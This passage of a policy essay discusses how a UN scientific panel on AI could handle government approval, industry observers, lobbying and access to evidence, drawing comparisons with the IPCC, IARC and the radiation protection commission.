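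Also, most governments that attend an IPCC approval session do not regularly take part. A small ministry might gain more from a written comment that the scientists must answer than from a seat in a session where it rarely speaks.

There is some evidence that governments use reports they did not approve. Edwards and Goh credit the food panel with shaping policy on land tenure and nutrition. They also report that more than 100 countries have adopted the guidelines of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, a non-governmental body that recommends limits on exposure to electromagnetic fields, such as those from mobile phones. However, they saw a risk that governments would not take up the recommendations of the panel that reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, which was the most independent of the six they studied.

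These successes may not carry over to AI. A ready-made exposure limit saves a government the work of setting its own, but a finding that one of its companies tests products badly gives it more work and embarrasses it. A formal link to negotiations would help. The Paris Agreement made IPCC assessments an official input to the global stocktake, and the General Assembly acknowledges the radiation committee's reports in its resolutions. The Assembly could ask governments at the Global Dialogue to respond in writing to each of the AI panel's main findings, but not let them change the findings.

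It is still unclear what a panel can achieve when a government central to its subject rejects it. Desmarais (2026) reports that only the United States and Paraguay voted against the UN panel's members, while Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. That support is unusually broad, but most of the leading AI companies are American, and no voting rule can make an agreement on AI work without the United States. Giving the United States a right of approval would not have solved the problem, because it could then have blocked findings as well as ignored them.

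### Would rich observers dominate without a vote?

Observers without a vote can still obstruct a text, as the IPCC's early history shows. During the first two assessments, environmental and business groups could intervene while governments approved a summary. Hughes and colleagues report that at a 1995 session, people saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, interacting with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay the meeting. The IPCC then restricted what observers could do.

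The coalition was effective because it could work through governments that could block the text. If no government can do that, a company gains much less from such an alliance. It has to persuade the scientists, and the illustrative rules require it to do so in comments that its competitors and critics can read.

A large company could still hire ten specialists to write its comments, while a couriers' association might have nobody. Limiting each organisation to one set of comments would reduce the volume but not the difference in quality. Giving poorer organisations money for travel and technical help would do more to reduce that difference. The IPCC gives observers no financial assistance, so a panel that wanted to hear from couriers or patients would need a different rule.

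Private lobbying is harder to control. IARC can forbid contact around a meeting about a single substance, but the UN AI panel meets frequently online, and some of its members work for companies that would be observers. A complete ban on contact would therefore be unrealistic. The panel could instead require members to log any conversation with an observer about a draft and publish the log.

Companies would also keep control of the evidence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted an independent third party, outside government and industry, to help companies share information. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, created because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators. Pouget and colleagues suggest that such intermediaries could combine and anonymise sensitive data before publishing it. A panel could then learn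 that a type of failure was common without relying on one company's account. But it could not easily name the companies responsible, and companies might still report only what suited them.

Rules about observers don't cover some kinds of influence. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) offered governments an early design for a body inspired by the IPCC. Its seven authors include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind. Companies can therefore help to shape a panel before it has any observers, though in this case the involvement was public, and people who build AI can offer useful advice on how to assess it. The ties to donors that Ahmed alleged would not depend on observer status either.

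Excluding governments from a panel does not prevent companies from having links to the scientists who write its reports. The radiation protection commission, for example, has no government members, but Edwards and Goh note that critics have questioned its links to industry and accused it of selecting convenient data.

The hardest problem is that a panel cannot assess research nobody has done. If a developer never tests how its chatbot affects teenagers, and outsiders cannot get the data to study this themselves, the panel will have little to assess on that question, however well it manages its observers.
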